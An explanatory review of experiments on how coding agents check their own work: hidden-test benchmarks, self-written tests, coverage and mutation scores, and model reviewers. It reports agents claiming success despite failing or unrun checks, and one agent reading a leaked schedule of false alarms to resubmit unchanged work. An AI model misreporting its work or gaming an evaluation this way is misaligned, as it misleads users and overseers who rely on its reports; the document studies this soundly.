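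Different models also tend to fail on the same requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a BOBA-Bench chain, their first failures fell on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were independent. This resembles the shared errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but faulty requests would also produce this overlap.

Some of the requests are faulty. A language model sorted all 4,787 failures in the first attempts by cause, and a second model re-ran 1,733 doubtful cases. This review attributed 795 failures, about a sixth of the total, to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. These labels are rough, since no person checked them and nearly all of the doubtful requests had been passed at least once. Still, the true rate of agent errors is probably somewhat lower than the miss rate suggests.

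The rates also change quickly from one model to the next. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 within four months, and strict completion rose from 27.5% to 50.5% and then 55.8%, which corresponds to a drop in the failure rate per request from about 6% to 3%. The newest model in the experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol, dates from the end of September 2026.

### A passing run before submission

Cuadron and Gupta also looked at what agents had checked before they submitted. They randomly drew 300 misses and 300 accepted submissions, 60 of each from each of five models. They then used fixed rules to search the recorded commands and outputs for test runs, test results and claims of success. The sample comes from the earlier protocol, in which each chain was one conversation and ended at its first failed request.

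| Before submitting, the agent... | Misses | Accepted submissions |
|---|---|---|
| ran tests | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| wrote a test | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| saw a test fail | 76.7% | 62.3% |
| had a passing last run | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| had a passing last run and claimed success | 61.3% | 49.7% |

In 61.3% of the misses, the last test run passed and the agent claimed success without hedging. A second implementation of the same rules gave 56.3%, so the figure depends somewhat on how the rules are worded.

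A passing last run was not associated with fewer misses. It was slightly more common before a miss than before correct work, but the difference was small enough to be chance. By the formula for pass reliability, a pass multiplied the odds that the work was right by 0.73/0.78, or about 0.94, compared with about 2.3 in Luo and colleagues' result. A pass here was therefore no evidence that the work was right.

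The tasks differ, but the two results can both be true because they come from different stages of the agent's work. Luo and colleagues measured the first checks on the first complete solution, when many errors are still easy to expose. By the time an agent submits, it has repaired much of what its tests exposed, and most of the remaining errors are ones its tests cannot detect. Passing the final checks can therefore be poor evidence that the code is correct, even when earlier checks improved it a great deal.

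Agents wrote tests and saw failures more often before submitting solutions that failed the hidden tests. They probably test more when a request is difficult, so this pattern is weak evidence that testing causes errors.

In half of the 184 misses that followed a passing run and a claim of success, the agent had last run the project's existing test suite, which did not contain the hidden tests for the new request. In the other half, it had run its own script or a selection of tests.

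However, in at least 43 of the 300 misses, the agent's own output named a test that later failed in grading, and the last result the agent saw for that test was also a failure. Better tests would not have helped in those cases, because the agent submitted despite seeing the failure.

A later count covers 55,487 submissions from the ten models under the main protocol, with a new conversation for each request. Agents ran a test tool before 97% of them. Submissions that followed a passing run failed their own hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Pass reliability is therefore about 92%, only slightly above the 91.4% accuracy of trusting every submission regardless of its test runs.

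An agent that cannot run the program may still report having checked it. In *GameSWE*, 617 attempts to change a video game failed. The agent submitted 432 of these as complete. In at least 191, the agent reported in its final message that its own checks had passed or that it had verified the work.

Sion and April found that correct code can also come with weak tests. Their agent's programs passed every hidden test suite. In one service, the agent correctly tied certain access markers to the user but wrote no test for this. When Sion and April planted a fault that tied the markers to the login session instead, the faulty program passed all of the agent's tests, but an independent verifier detected the fault. The agent's tests would therefore not have caught this fault if someone had introduced it in a later change.

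### One message from outside

If an agent's own tests cannot reveal the remaining errors, even a little outside information might help. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with a message saying only that verification failed and that the agent should fix the project to meet the previous specification. The agent receives the message only when its project fails the hidden tests, so the message is always accurate by the benchmark's standard. A second model could not easily replace the hidden tests, since models that reviewed finished code did barely better than chance.

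Under the main protocol, the agent gets one repair round after each failure except at the last request. The round is a new conversation that contains the old specification and the message. With this help, average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The effect varied a great deal:

| Model | Chains completed without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 74% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 69% |
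| Claude Fable 5 | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 | 46% | 47% |

For three of the ten models, including the last two in the table, the gain could be due to chance. The share of chains in which a passing test broke also rose, by 3 to 9 points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the new conversation, in which the agent has to work out again what its earlier code does before repairing it.

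Cuadron and Gupta also gave three models a second look without the message, by restarting the conversation on the same broken code. The next request failed about as often as before, or slightly more often. With the message, the five models in the earlier protocol repaired 29% to 45% of their misses in one round. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. The agents presumably repaired the easier misses, which exaggerates this difference.

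Models repair more of their misses when the message also names the failing tests. In the earlier protocol, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its misses after the bare message and 46% when the message named the tests. For Kimi K3, the share rose from 30% to 47%. Repeating the bare message also helped, but it took about three rounds to match one round with the names, and more than 40% of the misses remained after eight rounds.

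The test names probably help because the agent can use them to locate the bug. In the order example, an agent told only "verification failed" would have to search the whole function for a bug it has already missed. If it saw that `test_order_of_exactly_100` had failed, it would know which input the function handles incorrectly.

Under the main protocol, the names made an even larger difference for the two models with complete results. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 17% of its misses after the bare message and 45% with the names, while GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 13% and 37%. Even after four rounds of the bare message, neither model had repaired as many misses as it did with the names. But repairs made with the names broke a previously passing test about 12% of the time, compared with 7% and 5% for the bare message.

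Cuadron and Gupta estimate that the computing time for one hidden check costs about a tenth of a cent. Their estimate leaves out the cost of writing the tests, which is the larger expense for anyone who doesn't already have them.

### When the message is wrong

Real users sometimes complain about correct code. To measure the effect of such complaints, Cuadron and Gupta ran GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on 100 chains each, rejecting some correct submissions at random while still reporting every real failure. Each chain ran in a single conversation and counted as complete only if every request passed, after a repair if necessary.

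| Messages the agent receives | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| Accurate only | 60% | 64% |
| Accurate, plus 1 in 10 correct submissions rejected | 58% | 64% |
| Accurate, plus 1 in 2 correct submissions rejected | 47% | 53% |

Occasional false alarms do little harm, even though they quickly outnumber the true ones. When one in ten correct submissions was rejected, GPT-5.6 received 147 false alarms and 58 true ones, so about 70% of its error reports were wrong. It still completed almost as many chains as it did with accurate messages, because its unnecessary repairs rarely broke correct code (only 1.4% of such rounds did, across all the false-alarm rates). At the highest rate, though, these rounds used a third of its model calls.

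Cuadron and Gupta had to run this experiment twice because they had first left the schedule of false alarms in files the agents could reach. In the first run, GPT-5.6 read at least one such file in 13% to 19% of attempts and answered 11% of the false alarms by resubmitting its work unchanged. The resubmission rate fell to 1.4% in the second run, when the files were out of reach.

False alarms do more damage under the main protocol, where each repair round starts without memory of the earlier work. When one in ten correct submissions was rejected, the five models with complete results broke a passing test in between 4% and 11% of the unnecessary rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 76% of the 100 chains with accurate messages and 71% at this rate of false alarms. When half of the correct submissions were rejected, it completed 67%, about the same as its 69% with no messages.

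## Experiments on the tests that models write for their own code

Some systems relied on self-written tests before today's coding agents. *CodeT* (2022), from researchers at Microsoft, had a model write many solutions and many tests for each problem, then favoured solutions that passed many of the tests and agreed with many of the other solutions. This raised the share of HumanEval problems that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 answered correctly from 47% to 66%. *Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, described an agent that ran its own tests, wrote itself a note about any failure, and tried again. With GPT-4, it solved 91% of HumanEval, up from 80%. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the score fell from 80% to 77%, and the researchers attributed the drop to the agent's tests. Of the solutions that passed those tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on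 MBPP.

### Tests written after faulty code

The expected value in a test can come from the task description or from the code under test. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how seeing a faulty program affects the tests a model then writes.

Konstantinou and colleagues first had to collect faulty programs. They had five models each write ten solutions to every task in three benchmarks: MBPP; BigCodeBench, whose tasks draw on 139 software libraries; and HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many tests added by outside researchers. They kept the solutions that ran without crashing but gave at least one wrong output, then discarded any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. If several were left for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest.

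The models then wrote tests for these programs. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct solution. A test that expects a wrong answer fails on the correct solution, so it did not count.

The main comparison imitates an ordinary session with a coding tool. The researchers gave the model a task, inserted a faulty program as its answer, and then asked it to write tests. These tests detected about 14% of the faults. When the same model wrote tests in a new conversation that contained only the task description, they detected 25%.

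Konstantinou and colleagues also tried giving the model the code and the description together in a new conversation, and three prompts meant to make it think harder. One asked for a summary of the code before the tests. Chain-of-thought prompting asked the model to reason about the expected behaviour first. Chain-of-verification had it draft tests, answer questions about them and correct its mistakes. The table shows how many percentage points fewer faults the tests detected than tests written from the description alone:

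| Model | Code and description | Summary first | Chain of thought | Chain of verification | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

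None of the three prompts offset the harm from seeing the code. The description also helped much less when the model saw the code too. Tests written from both detected only 1.9 points more than tests written from the code alone. On MBPP, even tests written from three deliberately weakened descriptions, without the code, detected 11 to 14 points more, on average, than tests written from the full description and the code.

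The models were small or older, the problems were short, and the selection favoured faults that are hard to expose. The figures of 14% and 25% are therefore a poor guide to how often self-written tests catch ordinary mistakes, and the gap between them is more useful. Even the tests written without the code missed three quarters of the faults. Some tools give the testing to a separate agent, which can work without seeing the code, but this doesn't help when both agents misread the problem in the same way.

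### Wrong expected values

Seeing the code made the tests worse, but not because they skipped the faulty lines. The tests executed more than 95% of the lines on average, in both the single conversation and the new one. Writing more tests didn't help. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected more faults with the 4,374 tests it wrote from the description alone than with the 7,789 it wrote with chain-of-verification.

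Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, whatever answer the test expected. Tests written from the description often had the lowest rate, yet they detected the most faults. So tests written with the code in view often used an input that exposed the fault but still failed to detect it, most likely because their expected answers were wrong. The researchers did not examine those answers directly.

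*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a Java method that compares two pieces of text. A program can store text in different forms, such as a `String` or a `StringBuilder`, and the method should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" in either form. A faulty version returned false whenever the forms differed. A model shown this version wrote a test that required the comparison to return false. It wrote the same test for the corrected version, except that the required result was true. The first test uses exactly the input that reveals the bug, but it would fail if anyone fixed the method.

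Wrong expected values are easier to count when the code is right, because the test then fails. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write 14,320 test files for existing Java functions that the researchers assumed were correct. In 623 files, or about 4%, a test failed because it expected a result that the function does not give. An agent that trusts such a test may break correct code. If the code contains the same mistake as the test, the test passes and this kind of count misses the error.

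### Coverage and mutation scores

Developers often judge a test suite without knowing which bugs the code contains. One measure they can use is coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. Statement coverage counts statements, while branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, such as the true and false sides of an `if`. Coverage does not depend on what the tests expect, so a suite with no assertions can reach 100%.

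A mutation score is harder to inflate. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The score is the share of these copies, called mutants, on which at least one test fails. In the order example, one mutant would replace `total > 100` with `total >= 100`. The agent's tests use orders of 50 and 150, so they pass on this mutant too, which shows that no test covers an order of exactly 100.

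However, that mutant is the correct program. If the agent responds by adding a test for an order of 100 and takes the expected value from its own code, the test will pass on the faulty function and fail on the mutant. The mutation score then goes up, even though the suite now rejects the correct program. Mutation scores measure how well the tests detect changes in the code's present behaviour, which is useful only if that behaviour is right.

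Zhao and colleagues checked how well these scores track the detection of real bugs. They took 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of bugs that developers of open-source projects found and fixed. Eleven models, two of which ran both with and without a reasoning mode, wrote a total of 101,123 tests for the faulty and fixed versions of these methods. A suite detected a bug if one of its tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one.

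When the models had seen the fixed versions, average branch coverage and the mutation score were good at ranking models. Each had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs a model's tests detected, though with only 13 data points. Among suites from the same model, the correlations were weak, typically below 0.2 for coverage. The number of tests had little relation to either the mutation score or the bugs detected.

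When the models had seen the faulty versions, the link between coverage and bug detection was weak even across models. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for these suites. Mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the original program, so they would have had to discard the tests that exposed the bug.

When an agent has just written a function, nobody yet knows whether the code is right. The agent can still use a low coverage figure to find lines that no test has run, but a high figure is almost no evidence that its tests would catch a bug in that code.

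### Inputs that the tests leave out

Shi and colleagues looked for gaps that a single score would not show, using 895 complex Java functions and four models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. Each model produced tests in four ways: writing them directly, planning them first, revising a planned suite once after seeing which mutants it had missed, and using Panta, a tool that generates and repairs tests. About 72% of the resulting files compiled, ran and passed. Qwen3-Coder-30B produced more than half of the rest.

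For the usable files, Shi and colleagues listed the unusual inputs that each function could receive and checked whether the tests tried them:

| Input | Share of cases that the tests tried |
|---|---|
| Each value of a true-or-false input | about 93% |
| Empty text or an empty list | 39% |
| Null, meaning no value at all | 35% |
| A negative number | 24% |

The tests also did little to check code that runs only when something goes wrong. In Java, a `catch` block handles an error. Shi and colleagues emptied these blocks one at a time and reran the tests, which should have failed each time but did so for only 10% of the blocks. When the researchers emptied the fallback branch of a multi-way choice, which runs if none of the listed options applies, the tests failed 31% of the time.

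The assertions themselves were stronger, although they checked some kinds of result more loosely. Tests that reached a return value the researchers had altered failed 84% of the time. When the researchers replaced the contents of a returned object with default values, the tests failed only 33% of the time, often because they checked little more than that the function had returned something.

Prompts made more difference here than in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.4 tried null as an input in 33% of cases when it wrote tests directly, 66% when it planned first and 69% when it also saw the missed mutants. A plan or a missed mutant can remind a model of an input it forgot, and a forgotten input is easier to fix than a wrong belief about the answer. But even when GPT-5.4 saw the missed mutants, its tests checked only 13% of the `catch` blocks.

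The gaps may be somewhat smaller than the table shows. The analysis could not determine the value of 29% of the test inputs, and some functions do not need to handle null because no caller would ever pass it. But the complexity of the functions does not fully explain the gaps. In a separate set of 700 simpler functions, negative numbers and empty inputs were again among the cases that tests covered least.

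### Human mistakes and model mistakes

The choice of test inputs also determines whose errors a suite catches. Ma and colleagues found that model-written suites miss bugs in human-written code more often than bugs in model-written code. They built a benchmark, TCGBench, from 1,840 programming-contest problems, with an average of 37 wrong human submissions per problem.

Researchers asked models to write 50 complete tests per problem, then removed the many tests whose expected values were wrong. The remaining suites often detected fewer than 60% of the wrong submissions, and they caught every wrong submission on fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily and did substantially better on them than on official contest tests.

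A comparison on 270 recent problems, with 50 tests per problem, separates two sources of help:

| Where the tests come from | Wrong submissions detected | Problems where every wrong submission failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes inputs and answers (TestChain) | 68% | 12% |
| Random inputs, answers from a correct program | 81% | 17% |
| Inputs based on human solutions, answers from a correct program (SAGA) | 91% | 33% |

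In SAGA, Ma and colleagues' own method, a model analyzes correct human solutions and pairs of wrong and later correct attempts by the same person, then uses what it finds to write scripts that generate test inputs. The gain over random inputs suggests that past human mistakes are a good guide to what to test. But an agent working on a new feature usually has neither these mistakes nor a correct program to supply the expected outputs.

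When a model tests its own new code, most of the errors are made by a model, so failing to catch human errors matters less. The problem is more serious when an agent repairs code that people wrote, or leaves tests in the project that people later rely on. The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, so the detection rates are probably out of date.

### Agents with and without test files

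An agent might do as well without self-written tests if they have so many gaps. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The agents used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model type commands and includes advice to test edge cases. The model decides whether to write a test file.

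| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and still solved more tasks than three models that nearly always did. But it may simply be a better programmer, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tests. Chen and colleagues therefore ran four of the models again with a different prompt. They told two of them to write at least one new test file and the other two not to write any:

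| Model and new instruction | Tasks where the model switched as told | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, no new tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, no new tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

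None of the changes is statistically significant. The number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) changed far more. Without new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking read 49% fewer tokens per task. When GPT-5.2 had to add tests, it wrote 20% more tokens but solved the same number of tasks, because it solved 27 that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved.

This doesn't show that tests are useless, because an agent without a test file could still run the project's existing tests or try out its code with a one-line command. Chen and colleagues did not count either as writing a test. The experiment therefore compares two ways of checking and has no group that went without checks. The intervals also don't rule out real harm from the ban. Kimi K2 Thinking could have lost as many as 32 of the 500 tasks because of it. Each condition had only one run per task,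 and some of the original runs used a slightly different version of the agent program.

The number of solved tasks also doesn't measure how useful a test is after the task is finished. Sion and April planted a fault that passed all of an agent's tests, which shows how a missing test can let a fault go undetected later.

Across the five models that wrote enough of these files to analyse, the files contained 44,196 statements that print a value and only 8,796 assertions, so many were not tests in the usual sense. A print statement doesn't specify the expected value. The agent has to judge whether the output looks right, and a later developer can't rerun the check to get a pass or a fail. Prints are still useful for finding out what a program does, which may be why agents write so many.

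### Asking for a better technique

Developers have testing techniques that go well beyond a few typed-in examples, and a user can ask an agent to use one by name. The programmer Dan Luu tried this with OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026). The agent had to implement Zstd, a widely used data compression format, in the programming language Rust. In an earlier experiment with the same task, Luu gave agents the official specification but no tests or internet access.

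The new experiment compared 26 prompts, including one with no extra instructions, and four "skills", which are longer files of instructions that an agent can load. Each prompt had 80 runs at medium effort and 80 at high effort. Luu measured how many programs passed every hidden test.

Luu wrote down predictions in advance, most of them with little confidence:

| Prediction | Confidence | Result |
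|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development will do worse than average | 55% | It did |
| Formal methods, which prove or check properties mathematically, will not stand out | 52% | They did not |
| Three ready-made testing skills will not stand out | 55% to 65% each | All three did worse than average |

Luu was also 95% confident that adding "Make no mistakes" would not help. No technique was far ahead of the rest, and the prompt with no extra instructions did well above average. The three lowest-scoring techniques were Verus (a tool for proving that Rust code meets a specification), Alloy (a tool for checking abstract models) and differential testing. Luu warns against reading much into the exact order.

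The agents' own tests are more informative than the ranking. Agents often kept writing their usual tests and added a token use of the technique. With Verus, they proved facts about simple arithmetic that seldom caused bugs, and some of the proofs only restated their own assumptions. The QuickCheck library tests rules that should always hold by trying many random inputs. In 63 of 160 runs, the agent gave it only one rule. Many of the random inputs were not valid Zstd data, so the program rejected them before reaching the difficult code.

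Some tests could not detect the bugs they were meant to catch. One part of Zstd splits data into four streams, and a program can mix up their order. Some agents tested this with four identical streams, which give the same result in any order. Others tested whether the program read bits in the right direction, but used data that is the same forwards and backwards. Both kinds of test run the faulty code, so they raise coverage without helping to find the bug.

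In Luu's experiment, agents told to use test-driven development were more likely to fail the hidden test for the four streams than agents given no extra instructions, even though they wrote more tests of that feature. In test-driven development, the developer writes a test that fails, then just enough code to make it pass, and repeats. This seems at first to solve the problem Konstantinou and colleagues found, because the test is written before there is any code to copy. The agents given this instruction wrote twice as many tests as usual, and in 67 of 160 runs they had a failing test before writing much of the program, which never happened without extra instructions.

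Konstantinou and colleagues counted the faults that tests detected in finished, mostly short programs, while Luu checked whether the agent's final program was correct. One explanation, which Luu quotes from the programmer Yossi Kreinin, is that people learn which cases are hard by writing the code, so tests written beforehand tend to cover the easy ones. That seems more likely for a compression format than for a ten-line function. Luu isn't convinced that it explains the agents' behaviour, and the data can't show whether it does.

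Agents also don't reliably follow the method. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, reports that they often write the code before the tests, or never check that a new test fails. Others write more code than the current test needs, so the next test passes as soon as they add it. Even with a prompt that worked fairly well, every session had some of these faults.

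Differential testing compares two versions of a program on the same inputs. The agent used some form of it in 135 of the 160 runs, but never built two full implementations. In the cases where the comparison might have caught a bug, it failed because the agent had written the same thing twice, bug included, a problem similar to the one Knight and Leveson found. Luu sometimes avoids this by telling agents to start separate copies that cannot see each other's work, but the agents in the experiment generally did not do so on their own.

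## Experiments in which a model judges finished code by reading it

Tests need expected values, and a model that misread the request will often get those wrong too. It takes less work to have the model read the finished code and judge whether it is correct, which requires no expected values. Many tools have a second model review each change this way before a person sees it. The verdict is useful only if the reviewer rejects wrong code more often than correct code, and in several experiments the two rejection rates differed only slightly.

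### ChatGPT checks its own work

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, wrote short programs in 13 languages, filled gaps in 52 programs where a security flaw was likely, and tried to repair 244 small buggy programs. The researchers then asked it whether each result was right, and used benchmark tests to check whether the programs worked. Three developers also read the repairs and reviewed the completed programs after a security scanner had checked them.

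When asked directly, the model approved most of its own flawed work: 12 of 13 completions that contained a vulnerability, 73 of 80 failed repairs, and between 83% and 98% of wrong programs, depending on the language and the benchmark. Yu and colleagues report lower error rates of 39% for programs, 25% for completions and 28% for repairs, because they divide by all outputs, including the correct ones.

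The wording of the question made a large difference. For the completed programs, 13 of which were vulnerable and 35 sound, the results were:

| What the model had to do | Vulnerable programs flagged | Sound programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Label the code vulnerable or not | 1 of 13 | 0 of 35 |
| Say whether it agrees that the code has no vulnerabilities | 7 of 13 | 11 of 35 |
| Say whether it agrees that the code has vulnerabilities | 10 of 13 | 31 of 35 |
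| Write a test report on vulnerabilities | 11 of 13 | 23 of 35 |

When asked a leading question, the model found most of the flaws, but it also flagged almost everything else. One sound program avoided SQL injection by passing an email address to the database separately from the query. The model agreed that this program was vulnerable and wrongly claimed that the program inserted the address directly into the query.

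GPT-4 did somewhat better in a smaller trial. When asked directly, it flagged 9 of 36 wrong Python programs and 17 of 38 wrong Java programs. Both models are several generations old, so these rates are out of date, but newer models used as reviewers still have the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms.

### Ten models review the same changes

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* includes a much larger review experiment with models from 2026. Cuadron and Gupta took 109 failed submissions by each of ten models from their chains of requests. They paired each one with a passing submission by the same model from another attempt at the same request. Each of the ten models then judged all 2,180 submissions without knowing which model had written them. Besides reading the code, the reviewers could write and run tests, with up to 60 model calls per review.

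On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, where flipping a coin would give 50%. These are seven of the ten:

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 0.03 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 1% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 41% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42% | 57% | 0.01 |
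| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 0.01 |

Youden's J is the detection rate plus the correct-pass rate, minus 1. A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. A reviewer that accepts everything detects nothing and passes all correct code, so its J is 0. A reviewer that rejects a random 60% of submissions without reading them detects 60% of the wrong code and passes 40% of the correct code, so its J is also 0. GPT-6 Astra's results were close to those of this random reviewer. It was far stricter than GLM-5.3 but no better at telling wrong code from correct code.

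Telling a lenient reviewer to be stricter may not help. If it is hardly better than chance at telling wrong submissions from correct ones, it will reject about one more correct submission for each additional wrong one it rejects. A stricter threshold improves J only if the detection rate rises by more than the correct-pass rate falls. Cuadron and Gupta measured one setting per reviewer, so some model might do better at another. But their ten reviewers ranged from very lenient to very strict, and none had a J above 0.15.

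Even acceptance by the best reviewer, Opus 5.5, is weak evidence that code is correct. The model accepted 92% of correct code and 77% of wrong code, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that the code is correct by about 1.2. If 91% of submissions are correct, about 92% of the ones it accepts are correct.

GPT-6 Astra, one of the strict reviewers, rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in 9% of pairs. Its overall rates imply that it rejected both versions in about half the pairs, and that it accepted the wrong version and rejected the correct one in roughly 7%. It seems to have reacted more to the request, or to the way models tend to answer it, than to the difference between the two versions.

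Running the code did not solve the problem. The reviewers ran their own tests in 94% to 98% of reviews, and excluding the reviews without such tests changes no rate by more than two percentage points. In at most 13% of the pairs where the comparison was possible, the wrong version failed their tests and the correct version passed. Running code shows what it does, but a reviewer must also know what it should do. In an earlier round, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and the developers' own correct code passed only 30% to 56% of their test suites.

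The three GPT models also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong submissions but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. They could not see who wrote the code, so they presumably found their own way of solving the problem more convincing.

Some of the hidden tests were faulty, so some of the "wrong" code may have been acceptable. Faulty tests explained roughly a sixth of the failures in the chains. Even if the same share of the "wrong" versions here were acceptable, a perfect reviewer would still reach a J of about 0.83. It matters more that the models that wrote the code had already tested it before submitting it. The reviewers therefore saw mostly errors that a model's checks had missed once, and they would probably do better on first drafts.

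### Judges that believe the agent

A reviewer can also read the record of an agent's work, including its final message, and decide whether the agent finished the job. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied "false successes", in which an agent says it has completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. Unlike a silent error, a false success does not require the agent to have checked anything.

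The runs came from two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customers, so its tasks are not programming tasks. In AppWorld, coding agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and music. All of the shares below are shares of failed runs:

| Setting | Failed runs | False claims of success |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 48% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
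| AppWorld, runs that reported success or failure | 1,879 | 75.8% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the result independently, which may explain the low figure. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis because the benchmark has just one such setting. The AppWorld figure covers two agent designs that sometimes report failure and excludes two that report success whenever they finish. It also comes from old models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

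Advani asked five language models to read tau2-bench records, say whether the agent had completed the task, and give a confidence. The verdict and confidence together give a score for how suspicious each run looks. Researchers often evaluate such scores with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the judge tends to rate real successes as more suspicious than false ones.

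The highest AUROC under any of the prompts was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's final message from the record. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's full task specification. For a reviewer that gives only yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is (1 + J)/2, so Opus 5.5's J of 0.15 in the review experiment corresponds to about 0.58. The two experiments used different models and very different tasks, but the judges in both scored not far above chance.

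The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. Advani also compared false successes with runs in which the agent reported failure. Both kinds of run had failed, so a judge that ignored the wording should score about 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they were much more likely to call a run a failure if the agent had reported it as one.

A simple text classifier did better on tau2-bench. It counts words and word pairs, gives more weight to those that are rare across records, and learns from labelled examples which of them go with false success. On tasks that were not in its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. If people reviewed the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of the runs they reviewed would be false alarms. The classifier also depends heavily on the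 vocabulary of its setting. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.66–0.70.

On AppWorld, the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but this comparison is unfair to the judges because it included only failed runs. In half of those runs, the agent reported its failure. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time would have scored 0.5.

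### Repairs to code that was already right

A false alarm does damage if an agent acts on it and breaks working code. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) tested two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on finding and fixing bugs in 800 C++ programs submitted to programming contests. Some of the programs were correct. Each model then received its own edited version as if it were new, for up to 100 rounds. In one variant, the model rewrote the whole file each round, and in the other it fixed only the most important bug.

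The table shows how often a round broke the program in runs that started from a correct one, and how often a round repaired the program in runs that started from a wrong one. The models' output had no randomness in these runs.

| Model and type of edit | Correct program broken | Wrong program repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one bug at a time | 29.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini, whole file | 16.5% | 10.1% |
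| Qwen, one bug at a time | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen, whole file | 9.9% | 1.9% |

All of these rates were lower with some randomness, but the damage rates were still higher than the repair rates. Some runs never settled on a final version. In one, Gemini changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then flagged the change as a bug in the next round and reversed it.

Whether another round of review helps depends on the share of programs that are already correct. If that share is p, one round breaks pβ of all the programs and repairs (1 − p)α, where β is the damage rate and α the repair rate. The number of correct programs goes up only if p is below α/(α + β). That threshold is about 38% for Gemini with whole-file edits and 7% for Gemini fixing one bug at a time. These figures are rough because the rates are averages over many rounds. If nine out of ten programs are already correct, any reviewer's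 repair rate must be more than nine times its damage rate for the number of correct programs to go up.

The models were small and the set-up was harsh. The prompts did not include the contest problem, so the models had to guess what each program was for, and they could not run anything. Newer agents did far less damage in Cuadron and Gupta's false-alarm experiment, where they had a specification, could run tests and kept a single conversation. About 98% of their unnecessary repair rounds left the work passing.

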